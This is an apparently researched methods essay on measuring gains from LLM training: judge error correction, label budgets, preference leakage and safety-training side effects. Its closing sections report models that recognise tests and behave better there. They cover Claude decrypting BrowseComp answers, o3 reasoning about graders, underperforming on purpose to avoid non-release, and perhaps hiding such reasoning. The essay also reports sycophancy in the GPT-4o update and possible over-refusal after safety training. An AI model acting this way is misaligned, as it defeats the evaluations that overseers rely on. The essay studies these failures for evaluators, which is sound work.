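Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each response. Let $\theta$ be the share of responses that are truly good, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity (the share of good responses it accepts) and $q_0$ its specificity (the share of bad responses it rejects). The judge accepts a share $q_1$ of the good responses and wrongly accepts a share $1-q_0$ of the bad ones, so the score it reports is

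$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(q_0+q_1-1) + (1-q_0)$, and solving for $\theta$ gives the correction

$$\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The formula also works for win rates if "good" means that people would prefer the evaluated arm's response. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 overstates any true score below 75% and understates any above it.

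The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, measures how well the judge separates good responses from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad responses equally often. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both arms, the reported gap between them is $J$ times the true gap. If $J$ is 0.7, a true gain of 10 points would show up as 7, and dividing by 0.7 would recover the 10.

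### When the error rates differ between arms

Now suppose the new method doesn't improve the model but makes its wrong answers more confident and better formatted, so that the judge accepts more of them. Both arms are truly 60% correct:

| | Old arm | New arm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Judge's score | 62% | 70% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 60% |
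| Corrected with the old arm's error rates | 60% | 71.4% |

The judge's scores show a gain of 8 points. Correcting each arm with its own error rates removes this gain. But human labels take time and money, so the team may well reuse the ones it collected for the old arm, and the correction would then widen the false gain to 11.4 points.

This happens because, with shared error rates, the corrected gap is just the raw gap divided by $J$, here 8/0.7. Since $J$ is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, a shared correction always enlarges the raw gap, whether or not the gap is real. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error for the arm with borrowed rates:

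$$\frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J},$$

where $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are that arm's sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones. In the example this is $(0 + 0.4 \times 0.2)/0.7$, or 11.4 points.

Lee and colleagues' correction stays valid even if the labelled set and the test set contain different shares of good responses, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. They acknowledge that length or style could change those rates, and suggest estimating separate rates for short and long responses. But a new training method can change many features of the responses at once, so labelling some responses from each arm is safer.

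### Starting from the human labels

Once a team has human labels for each arm, the correction formula is no longer the best way to use them. Prediction-powered estimators start from the human labels and use the judge only to adjust for the luck of the sample. The version that Fiedler tests, PPI++, is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of labelled responses that people approve, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's acceptance rates on all the responses and on the labelled ones. Suppose people approve 61% of a labelled sample from the new arm. The judge accepts 72% of that sample but 70% of the whole set, which suggests that the sample was slightly too favourable. The variance is lowest when $\lambda$ is about 0.57, so the estimate is 61 − 0.57 × 2, or about 60%. As the judge gets worse, $\lambda$ shrinks towards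 zero and the estimate approaches $\bar Y$. The correction formula, however, becomes unstable because it divides by a $J$ close to zero.

Fiedler simulated comparisons with a true gap of 5 points between the arms. With one arm's $J$ fixed at 0.3, the shared correction became more biased as the other arm's $J$ rose. Once the difference in $J$ reached 0.3, the correction was worse than using the judge's raw scores. The 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true gap about 95% of the time across the whole range.

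A test on real data went less smoothly. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and the judges saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer. The answer key took the place of human labels. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
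|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology the raw scores already had the wrong sign, and the shared correction made the error much larger, with an interval far from zero. Gemma 4 31B, the other judge, showed the same pattern. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so its error rates on Qwen's answers were badly wrong for Gemma's. Part of this may be because the judges assessed whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, while the answer key shows only whether the final letter was right. A model can reach the right letter by poor reasoning.

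PPI++ got the sign right but overstated the lead by 10 points. Fiedler used a single random split between labelled and test questions, and an unlucky split could explain the error. The second judge's similar result isn't independent confirmation because it came from the same split.

Fiedler proposes reporting $J$ for each arm, and the difference in $J$ between them, with confidence intervals. In biology, Mistral Large's $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference excluded zero, which was a clear warning against sharing error rates. In mathematics, the values were 0.40 and 0.52 and the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident false lead for Qwen. The diagnostics can therefore show that sharing error rates is unsafe, but not that it is safe. They also require labels from both arms, so sharing saves no labeling the first time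 a team compares the arms.

### How many labels each arm needs

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses the judge graded, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good responses in the labelled set. Letting the judge grade more responses shrinks only the first term.

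In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. Most uses would need more labels. The judge in the example accepts 30% of responses and has a specificity of 0.7, so the corrected score is exactly zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge accepted 50% of responses, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take around 900 labels. In their test on Chatbot Arena votes, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

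We can work out the numbers for the two arms in the invented example. The table gives the labels needed to estimate each arm's score to within 5 points either way, if people label a random sample and the judge grades a very large number of responses:

| Method | Old arm ($J$ = 0.7) | New arm ($J$ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 370 | 370 |
| Correction formula, own error rates | 370 | 920 |
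| PPI++ | 185 | 265 |

With the correction formula, using the judge doesn't improve the estimate for the old arm and makes it much worse for the new one. Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for real judges. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to be more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. When the true score is 50%, a judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% to match the precision of those labels. On AlpacaEval, where judging is easier, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough to pass the threshold.

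Comparing the arms takes more labels than estimating either score. Detecting a true 5-point difference with 80% probability would take about 1,500 labels per arm without a judge and about 900 with PPI++. Labelling both arms' responses to the same prompts would reduce both numbers. A team with only 100 labels per arm can still detect a large difference in the judge's error rates, but it shouldn't claim to have confirmed a gain of a few points.

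The annotators should label randomly chosen responses from each arm without knowing which arm produced them. If they label only the responses on which two judges disagree, for instance, the estimates will apply to those hard cases and not to the whole test.

### What the labels themselves leave open

All these methods treat the human label as the truth, but annotators make mistakes too. Awuni and colleagues kept the labels of two annotators, who agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons. Random mistakes shrink the measured difference. If annotators mislabel 10% of both good and bad responses, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8. Systematic mistakes are worse. The equation for the judge's score also applies to people, so if annotators accept more of the new arm's wrong answers because those answers sound confident, the corrected score will contain a false gain. Collecting more labels from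 the same annotators will only make that gain look more certain.

For factual questions, a team can reduce such mistakes by giving annotators sources and enough time to check them. Other questions, such as how blunt a model should be with a grieving user, have no answer that everyone would accept. Suppose 60% of people approve of each response from an arm. With a large panel, a majority vote would label nearly every response good and give the arm a score near 100%, while averaging the individual votes would give 60%. Lee and colleagues suggest that in such cases the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements. The team would then report how approval divides among its annotators, and who they were.

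Sometimes the majority's preference is the wrong target. Participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic response about half the time, so a judge corrected to match them would still often choose sycophantic responses. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model needs a label based on the behaviour itself, such as whether the model drops a correct answer when the user objects.

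## When baseline, length and judge errors combine

A bug that weakens a baseline may also make its responses shorter. A judge that favours long responses then penalises the baseline again. If the judge is related to the model that labelled the training data, it may also favour the new method for that reason. A team that measures each effect separately and subtracts them all from the reported gain can easily get the wrong total, because two corrections may subtract the same points twice.

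### Two corrections that overlap

Suppose a new method wins 62% of comparisons with a baseline. Its responses average 300 words and the baseline's average 200. The team then finds and fixes a bug in the baseline, which now writes better responses averaging 250 words. These are the new method's win rates:

| | Faulty baseline | Repaired baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw** | 62% | 57% |
| **Length-controlled** | 56% | 54% |

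Repairing the baseline alone lowers the 62% figure by 5 points, and controlling for length alone lowers it by 6. Making both corrections lowers it by 8 points, to 54%, rather than by 11, because 3 points are counted in both. Those 3 points come from the faulty baseline's short responses, which the repair partly fixes and the length control adjusts for. The repair halves the length gap from 100 words to 50, and the effect of length control also halves, from 6 points to 3.

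Length therefore appears to explain half of the original 12-point lead if length control comes first, but only a quarter if the repair comes first. It is clearer to report that 2 points disappear only with the repair, 3 only with length control and 3 with either, and that 4 remain after both.

Corrections can also reinforce each other. If the bug had made the baseline's responses too long, the repair would have shortened them and widened the length gap, so length control would have removed more points than before. Comparing the baseline's average length before and after the repair shows whether to expect a larger or smaller length correction.

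### Adding the judge's errors

The 54% is still the judge's verdict, not people's. Here sensitivity and specificity are how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the new method and when they prefer the baseline. The correction formula gives very different answers for three judges that would all report 54%:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Human preference for the new method |
|---|---|---|
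| 0.80 | 0.80 | 56.7% |
| 0.82 | 0.78 | 53.3% |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 48.3% |

Youden's $J$ is 0.6 in all three rows, yet the correction raises the gain in the first, lowers it in the second and reverses it in the third. Errors that are equally common in both directions pull every win rate towards 50%, so correcting them enlarges the lead. Errors that favour the new method can produce a measured lead even when the two methods are equally good, so correcting them can shrink or reverse the lead.

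If people have no preference, the win rate measured by the judge is 50% plus half the amount by which its sensitivity exceeds its specificity. If that difference is 8 points, a measured win rate of 54% is a tie. With 400 labelled comparisons, split evenly between wins and losses, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±8 points, which would barely be narrow enough to distinguish the first row from the last.

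The judge correction can overlap with length control too. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judgment errors, such as missing a factual mistake, from judgment biases, in which something irrelevant like length sways the verdict. Sensitivity and specificity include both. Suppose the team measured a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75 on ordinary responses from the repaired comparison, where the new method's responses were longer. Those rates already reflect the judge's length bias, so the team should apply them to the raw 57%. This gives a human preference of 53.3%. Applying them to the length-controlled 54% would correct for length bias twice and turn a small win into a loss. To estimate what people would prefer at equal length, the team should give both arms the same length budget and collect human labels on those responses.

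### Feedback from GPT-4, examples from GPT-3.5

An early study of AI feedback shows how a weak baseline and a related judge can occur in the same pipeline. In learning from AI feedback, a model first imitates a "teacher" model's responses and then trains on a "critic" model's preferences. Popular open models had gained a lot from the second stage, but their SFT examples often came from GPT-3.5 and their feedback from the stronger GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the gain came from this mismatch.

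They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a dataset of chatbot conversations, and trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The main comparisons were:

| SFT examples | Feedback | Result on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | The usual baseline |
| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, the other 90% | Often over 10 points better than the usual baseline |
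| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As good as GPT-3.5 examples with GPT-4 feedback, or better |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, the other 90% | Little or no better than GPT-4 examples alone |

The feedback stage used DPO, and the win rates are against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Experiments with Claude as teacher and critic gave similar results. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the gains from feedback were "virtually entirely" due to the weaker teacher. Researchers who ran only the first two arms would have credited the whole gain to feedback.

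With Mistral 7B, DPO on GPT-4's feedback added 14.4 points to the score of the model trained on GPT-3.5 examples, and SFT on GPT-4's responses added roughly 20. PPO changed the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points across five settings. This is weak evidence about PPO itself, since the paper attributes the small gain partly to a limited compute budget.

The benefit of feedback also depended on the base model. Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback, so the team swapped the preference data between Llama and Mistral. Llama scored 45.0% with pairs built from its own responses and 47.6% with pairs from Mistral's. Mistral scored 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Poor preference data therefore doesn't explain Llama's low score.

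Sharma and colleagues suggest that feedback on a weak model's responses can't reinforce good responses that the model never writes. They illustrate this with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, where the teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave better results than learning from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of the student's choices. In the real experiments, however, each preference pair included a response from the teacher, so changing the teacher changed both the preference data and the SFT examples. The four arms therefore can't fully separate the two effects.

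### Other evidence on feedback and imitation

Other studies contradict the general claim that feedback adds nothing to imitation. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports that AI feedback can beat an SFT baseline even when the labelling model is no larger than the model being trained. However, this result doesn't show how well the model would have done by imitating the labelling model's own responses.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, made that comparison using responses from weak models. They filtered a preference dataset to remove every response from models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining preferred responses sharply lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks, from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

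An experiment with bold headings shows the difference more clearly. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, but DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. DPO with the opposite preference lowered the average from 5.9 to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. DPO had taught the model to use more or fewer headings, and the model went far beyond the numbers in the examples.

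In those experiments, the preferred responses were no better than what the model could already write. *Olmo 3* (2025) is a closer test of Sharma and colleagues' claim because it used a strong teacher. Further SFT on responses from Qwen3-32B lowered the scores of a model that had already been through SFT. DPO that preferred those responses to ones from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B produced strong gains in mathematics and coding. (This is the same kind of contrast that Blank and colleagues linked to sycophancy.)

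The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reused this preference data and at first found the opposite result, with the model scoring lower after DPO than before it. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Settings left over from earlier training had changed the top expert for 54% of tokens. Turning them off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then improved the responses without harming reasoning. Anyone who stopped after the first run might have concluded that DPO was useless, when the fault was in the set-up.

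These studies show that feedback can help even after SFT with a strong teacher, though none is a direct replication, since each used different models, data and tests. Sharma and colleagues' narrower point still holds. To credit a gain to feedback, a team needs an SFT arm trained on outputs from the same model that gave the feedback.

### When the judge is related to the training data

Sharma and colleagues used the same model and prompt for the critic and the evaluator. They expected this to favour the feedback arms, which had trained on the evaluator's preferences, so plain SFT's success looked even more surprising. But the model trained on GPT-4's responses had learned to write like GPT-4, so using GPT-4 as the judge may have favoured that model too.

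Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours students trained on its own responses. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts, and the team trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set. The same three models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

The leakage score compares the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the rates from both teachers in the pair. If the students are equally good, a score of 24% means that each teacher gives its own student a win rate of 62%. The average scores were:

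| Pair of teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Leakage could therefore produce the 62% win rate in the invented example without any difference in quality. The scores near zero could mean that GPT-4o and Llama have no such bias, or that each favours the other's students as much as its own, which this score can't detect.

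Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the training data, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| The judge's relation to the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It wrote the SFT examples | 23.6% |
| A model trained on its responses wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in its series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in its family wrote them | 2.8% |
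| It labelled preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

Leakage was more than four times as large when the judge had written the SFT examples as when it had only labelled preferences. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the choice of evaluator may therefore have favoured SFT on GPT-4's responses, the opposite of what they expected. With Mistral 7B, SFT on GPT-4's responses beat GPT-4 feedback by less than ten points, a gap that leakage might explain. They also used the original AlpacaEval win rate, which doesn't control for length, and GPT-4's responses may have been longer than GPT-3.5's. They could have tested for leakage simply by having Claude judge the models trained with GPT-4 and GPT-4 judge those trained with Claude.

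Judges in Li and colleagues' study did no better than chance at recognising their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether it does is not a useful check. A small text classifier, however, identified which of three students had written a response 82% of the time. Style explains part of the leakage. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the responses to remove stylistic cues lowered the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

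Li and colleagues used models from 2024, but the problem probably hasn't gone away. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that all its 2026 judges favoured their own answers, even those whose answers ranked among the weakest. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judges, measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, which allows for real differences in quality. It then subtracts the same excess for six control judges to allow for tastes that judges share. Most pairs of a judge and a related model still showed a bias.

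*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge can also pass hidden traits to a student through its scores, without writing any of the training examples. Using a different model for the final evaluation helps only if it differs enough from the training judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trained models with either Qwen2.5-3B or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, then graded them with GPT-OSS-120B. The final grader is a separate and stronger model, but it belongs to the same series as GPT-OSS-20B, so it may favour the models trained with that judge.

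Agreement between related models is therefore weak evidence of a gain. Models may agree because they reached the same answer independently, saw the same test questions in training, or inherited the same habits (*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, 2026).

### An order of checks

Changing the baseline changes the responses, and with them their length and the judge's error rates. A team can avoid repeating work by making its checks in this order:

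1. List every model that wrote examples, labelled preferences, supplied rewards or judged results, along with its family. Choose at least one judge from a family that had no part in training.
2. Repair and tune the baseline. If the new method uses feedback from a strong model, add an SFT arm trained on that model's responses.
3. Calculate raw and length-controlled win rates against both the old and the repaired baseline, and record the average lengths.
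4. Have the related and the unrelated judge grade the same responses. If the gain is much smaller with the unrelated judge, leakage is a likely cause, although the judges may also differ in other tastes.
5. Collect human labels on the final responses from both arms. This comes last because labels take the most work and the team may need new ones if either arm changes.

The judging prompt and any fixed reference model should stay the same throughout. When Feuer and colleagues varied the parts of the Arena-Hard evaluation, these two choices had the most effect. The mix of judges also matters. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge from the same model family as a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

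A team that wants to say how much of the original gain each error explains needs a full grid of eight win rates, one for each combination of baseline (old or repaired), score (raw or length-controlled) and judge (related or unrelated). Only the repaired baseline needs new training. Separating the labelling model's effect from the judge's takes more compute, because the team has to train a model with each labeller and have both judges grade both models.

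If the team claims only that its method wins, bounds on the win rate may be enough. Suppose the team in the invented example hasn't calculated the length-controlled win rate against the repaired baseline. It knows that the repair narrowed the length gap, so it can reasonably assume that the two corrections don't reinforce each other. Under that assumption, the corrections together remove between 6 points (if they overlap completely) and 11 points (if they don't overlap), so the missing win rate is between 51% and 56%, before allowing for sampling noise.

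The team can bound the judge's errors in the same way. Suppose a pilot study suggests that $J$ is about 0.6 and that sensitivity and specificity differ by no more than 10 points. A reported win rate of 65% then implies a human preference between 66.7% and 83.3%, so the team can claim a win without knowing the exact error rates. A reported 54% implies anything from 48.3% to 65%, so the team needs more human labels before it can say which method people prefer.

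## Looking for side effects and for gains that exist only in the test

A method can still win after a team corrects for length and judge bias, yet leave the model worse overall. For instance, the model may refuse more harmless requests, which would barely change its win rate on ordinary chat prompts. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means only that it scored better on a set of tests someone built. So before a team credits a component with an improvement, it should find out what else the component changed and whether the improvement also appears outside the test.

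### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI normally tests many small changes to its training separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. This update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One of them was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its detailed account, published a week after the release, OpenAI is careful about how firmly it states each cause:

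| Explanation | How OpenAI qualifies it |
|---|---|
| Each change may have contributed to sycophancy once combined with the others | An "early assessment" |
| Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check | "We believe" |
| User feedback amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable responses | "Likely" |
| Memory makes sycophancy worse | Seen in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

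A few days earlier, OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said without qualification that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether the changes were harmless separately and became harmful only in combination. None of its launch tests measured sycophancy, so the changes "had looked beneficial individually" only on tests of other things. Each could have made the model slightly more sycophantic, with the effects simply adding up. If the harm came from an interaction, OpenAI needed to test combinations, but if it was a sum, a sycophancy test on each separate change might have been enough. Scoring the single-change models and the combined model on the same sycophancy test would distinguish the two explanations, but the account doesn't include such scores.

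OpenAI ran many tests before the launch. The update generally did well on the company's standard datasets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users. But the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the update had also used to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure whether or not it had become more useful.

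Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing. OpenAI launched anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes the decision to a habit of trusting whatever one can measure, since OpenAI was weighing a few people's unease against something like hundreds of favourable signals.

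Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems such as hallucination or deception block a launch even when the A/B test looks good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

### Reasoning ability after safety training

Researchers have measured one side effect of alignment training in some detail. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model, s1.1-32B, had become much better at mathematics and science through reasoning training, but also much more willing to answer harmful questions. They fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response has the same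 short thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length first. They then tested it on 1,000 new harmful prompts and three reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
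| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. That loss is far too large to be noise in the test questions. SafeChain's 7.1-point drop in average score is less certain, because three of AIME's 30 questions account for almost half of it. The 4.2-point drop on MATH-500 is better evidence, because it is a little over twice its standard error if we treat the two scores as independent.

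Other starting models gave different results. After training on SafeChain, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost one point on GPQA (two of 198 questions), but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points on GPQA, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. SafeChain's developers had reported that their data made models safer and also improved reasoning on some benchmarks. Safety training clearly can damage reasoning, but the size of the loss measured with one dataset or model doesn't carry over to another.

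It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the safety content. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a method for avoiding this damage, defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training, and attributes the whole drop to that training. But a thousand examples with an identical short thought may teach a model to stop thinking, whatever the examples are about. Training on harmless questions, with the same short thought and a direct answer, would test this. If accuracy fell just as far, refusals wouldn't be the cause. The large gap between DirectRefusal and SafeChain suggests that the format of the responses is a cause, although *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, so brevity can't fully explain the damage.

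A model that refused every request would give no harmful answers. Huang and colleagues measured only reasoning accuracy and harmful answers, so the 0.8% doesn't show whether the DirectRefusal model also refuses harmless requests. One of their examples of a harmful question asks what the F-word is in Spanish, which many people would want a model to answer.

Ordinary chat models can lose abilities too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which RLHF reduced performance at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the most effective remedy tested, but a small loss remained.

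### Trades inside a single score

If Huang and colleagues had reported only an overall score, averaging reasoning accuracy and the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely, the untreated reasoning model would have scored 51.5, SafeChain 62.8 and DirectRefusal 65.8. DirectRefusal would have ranked first despite losing half its reasoning ability. SafeChain would overtake it only if reasoning counted for more than about 56% of the score, and the data don't determine the right weight. A team that wants an overall score should at least publish the component scores beside it.

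A trade can also take place within one benchmark. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and the net score was slightly lower, within the error bars. With invented numbers, and a net score of right answers minus wrong ones, it works like this:

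| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Newer model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

The newer model gives 50% more wrong answers, which matters a great deal to someone asking about a drug dose. People sometimes blame reinforcement learning for this kind of overconfidence, since rewarding correct answers without penalising wrong ones encourages guessing. Comparing the Mythos models can't confirm that, because two releases differ in far more than one training stage. A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether a wrong answer earns a lower reward than no answer.

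Average accuracy can rise while a model loses variety. For example, a model might solve every problem in a set half the time before training, then always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest afterward. Its accuracy on a single attempt has risen from 50% to 60%, but the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds has fallen from 94% to 60%. This loss matters to a developer who plans to sample several answers and keep the best one, or to do more reinforcement learning. Reporting accuracy for both one attempt and several would reveal it.

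### Models that recognise the test

A gain can also exist only in the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and decrypted the answers. A component that made this more common would raise the score without making the model better at searching.

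In tests of alignment the worry is that a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a tendency known as evaluation awareness. Let $a$ be the share of test scenarios the model recognises, $m_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those and $m_0$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 80% and changes nothing else, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 17% to 8%, but the model would behave the same as before with real users.

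Those values of $a$ are within the range developers have seen. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the model's rate of saying it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% over training.

The increase need not come from alignment training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), OpenAI researchers tracked the company's o3 model through part of its reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The share of responses in which the model mentioned that its alignment might be under test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the trend, because a broader category of reasoning about graders and oversight also grew in scenarios where reasoning length hardly changed.

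When a team compares a new release with an old one, the new model's greater awareness of being tested is a confounder if it came from capability training and a mediator if it came from the new alignment method. The distinction makes little practical difference here, because good behaviour that stops when the test ends should not count as a gain in either case.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that separates test prompts from ordinary user prompts. In two OLMo 3 models, the base version already had one, SFT made the separation clearer, and later stages left it almost unchanged. If this holds for other models, a model's ability to recognize tests is less likely to distort a comparison of two preference losses that start from the same SFT model than a comparison of models before and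 after SFT. However, the separation could partly reflect a difference in style between benchmark questions and real chats.

### Estimating how much of the gain depends on recognition

The easiest way to estimate test awareness is to count how often a model mentions a test, but this misses awareness that the model doesn't put into words. In the six models Heidari and colleagues studied, at least 93.9% of responses to an honesty test contained no hint of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses contained one (rank correlation below 0.19).

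A model may reason less about graders or oversight for a good or a bad reason. In a scenario that tempts a model to falsify a log, Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released version of o3 with the model at the end of the capability training they studied. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in the released version, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The later training may have taught the model to act well for good reasons, or only to keep such reasoning out of its written thoughts, and they can't yet tell which. Results in other scenarios were less encouraging. In one where a high score would have prevented the model's release, deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about oversight more than doubled.

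Even a perfect count of the scenarios a model recognises as tests wouldn't give the size of the effect, because those scenarios are probably more extreme than the rest. The team has to change the model's awareness and see whether its behaviour changes. Schoen and Nitishinskaya recall that OpenAI and Apollo Research's 2025 study of anti-scheming training found that o3's remarks about alignment tests causally influenced its rate of misaligned behaviour, but they don't say how much of the improvement from training was due to awareness.

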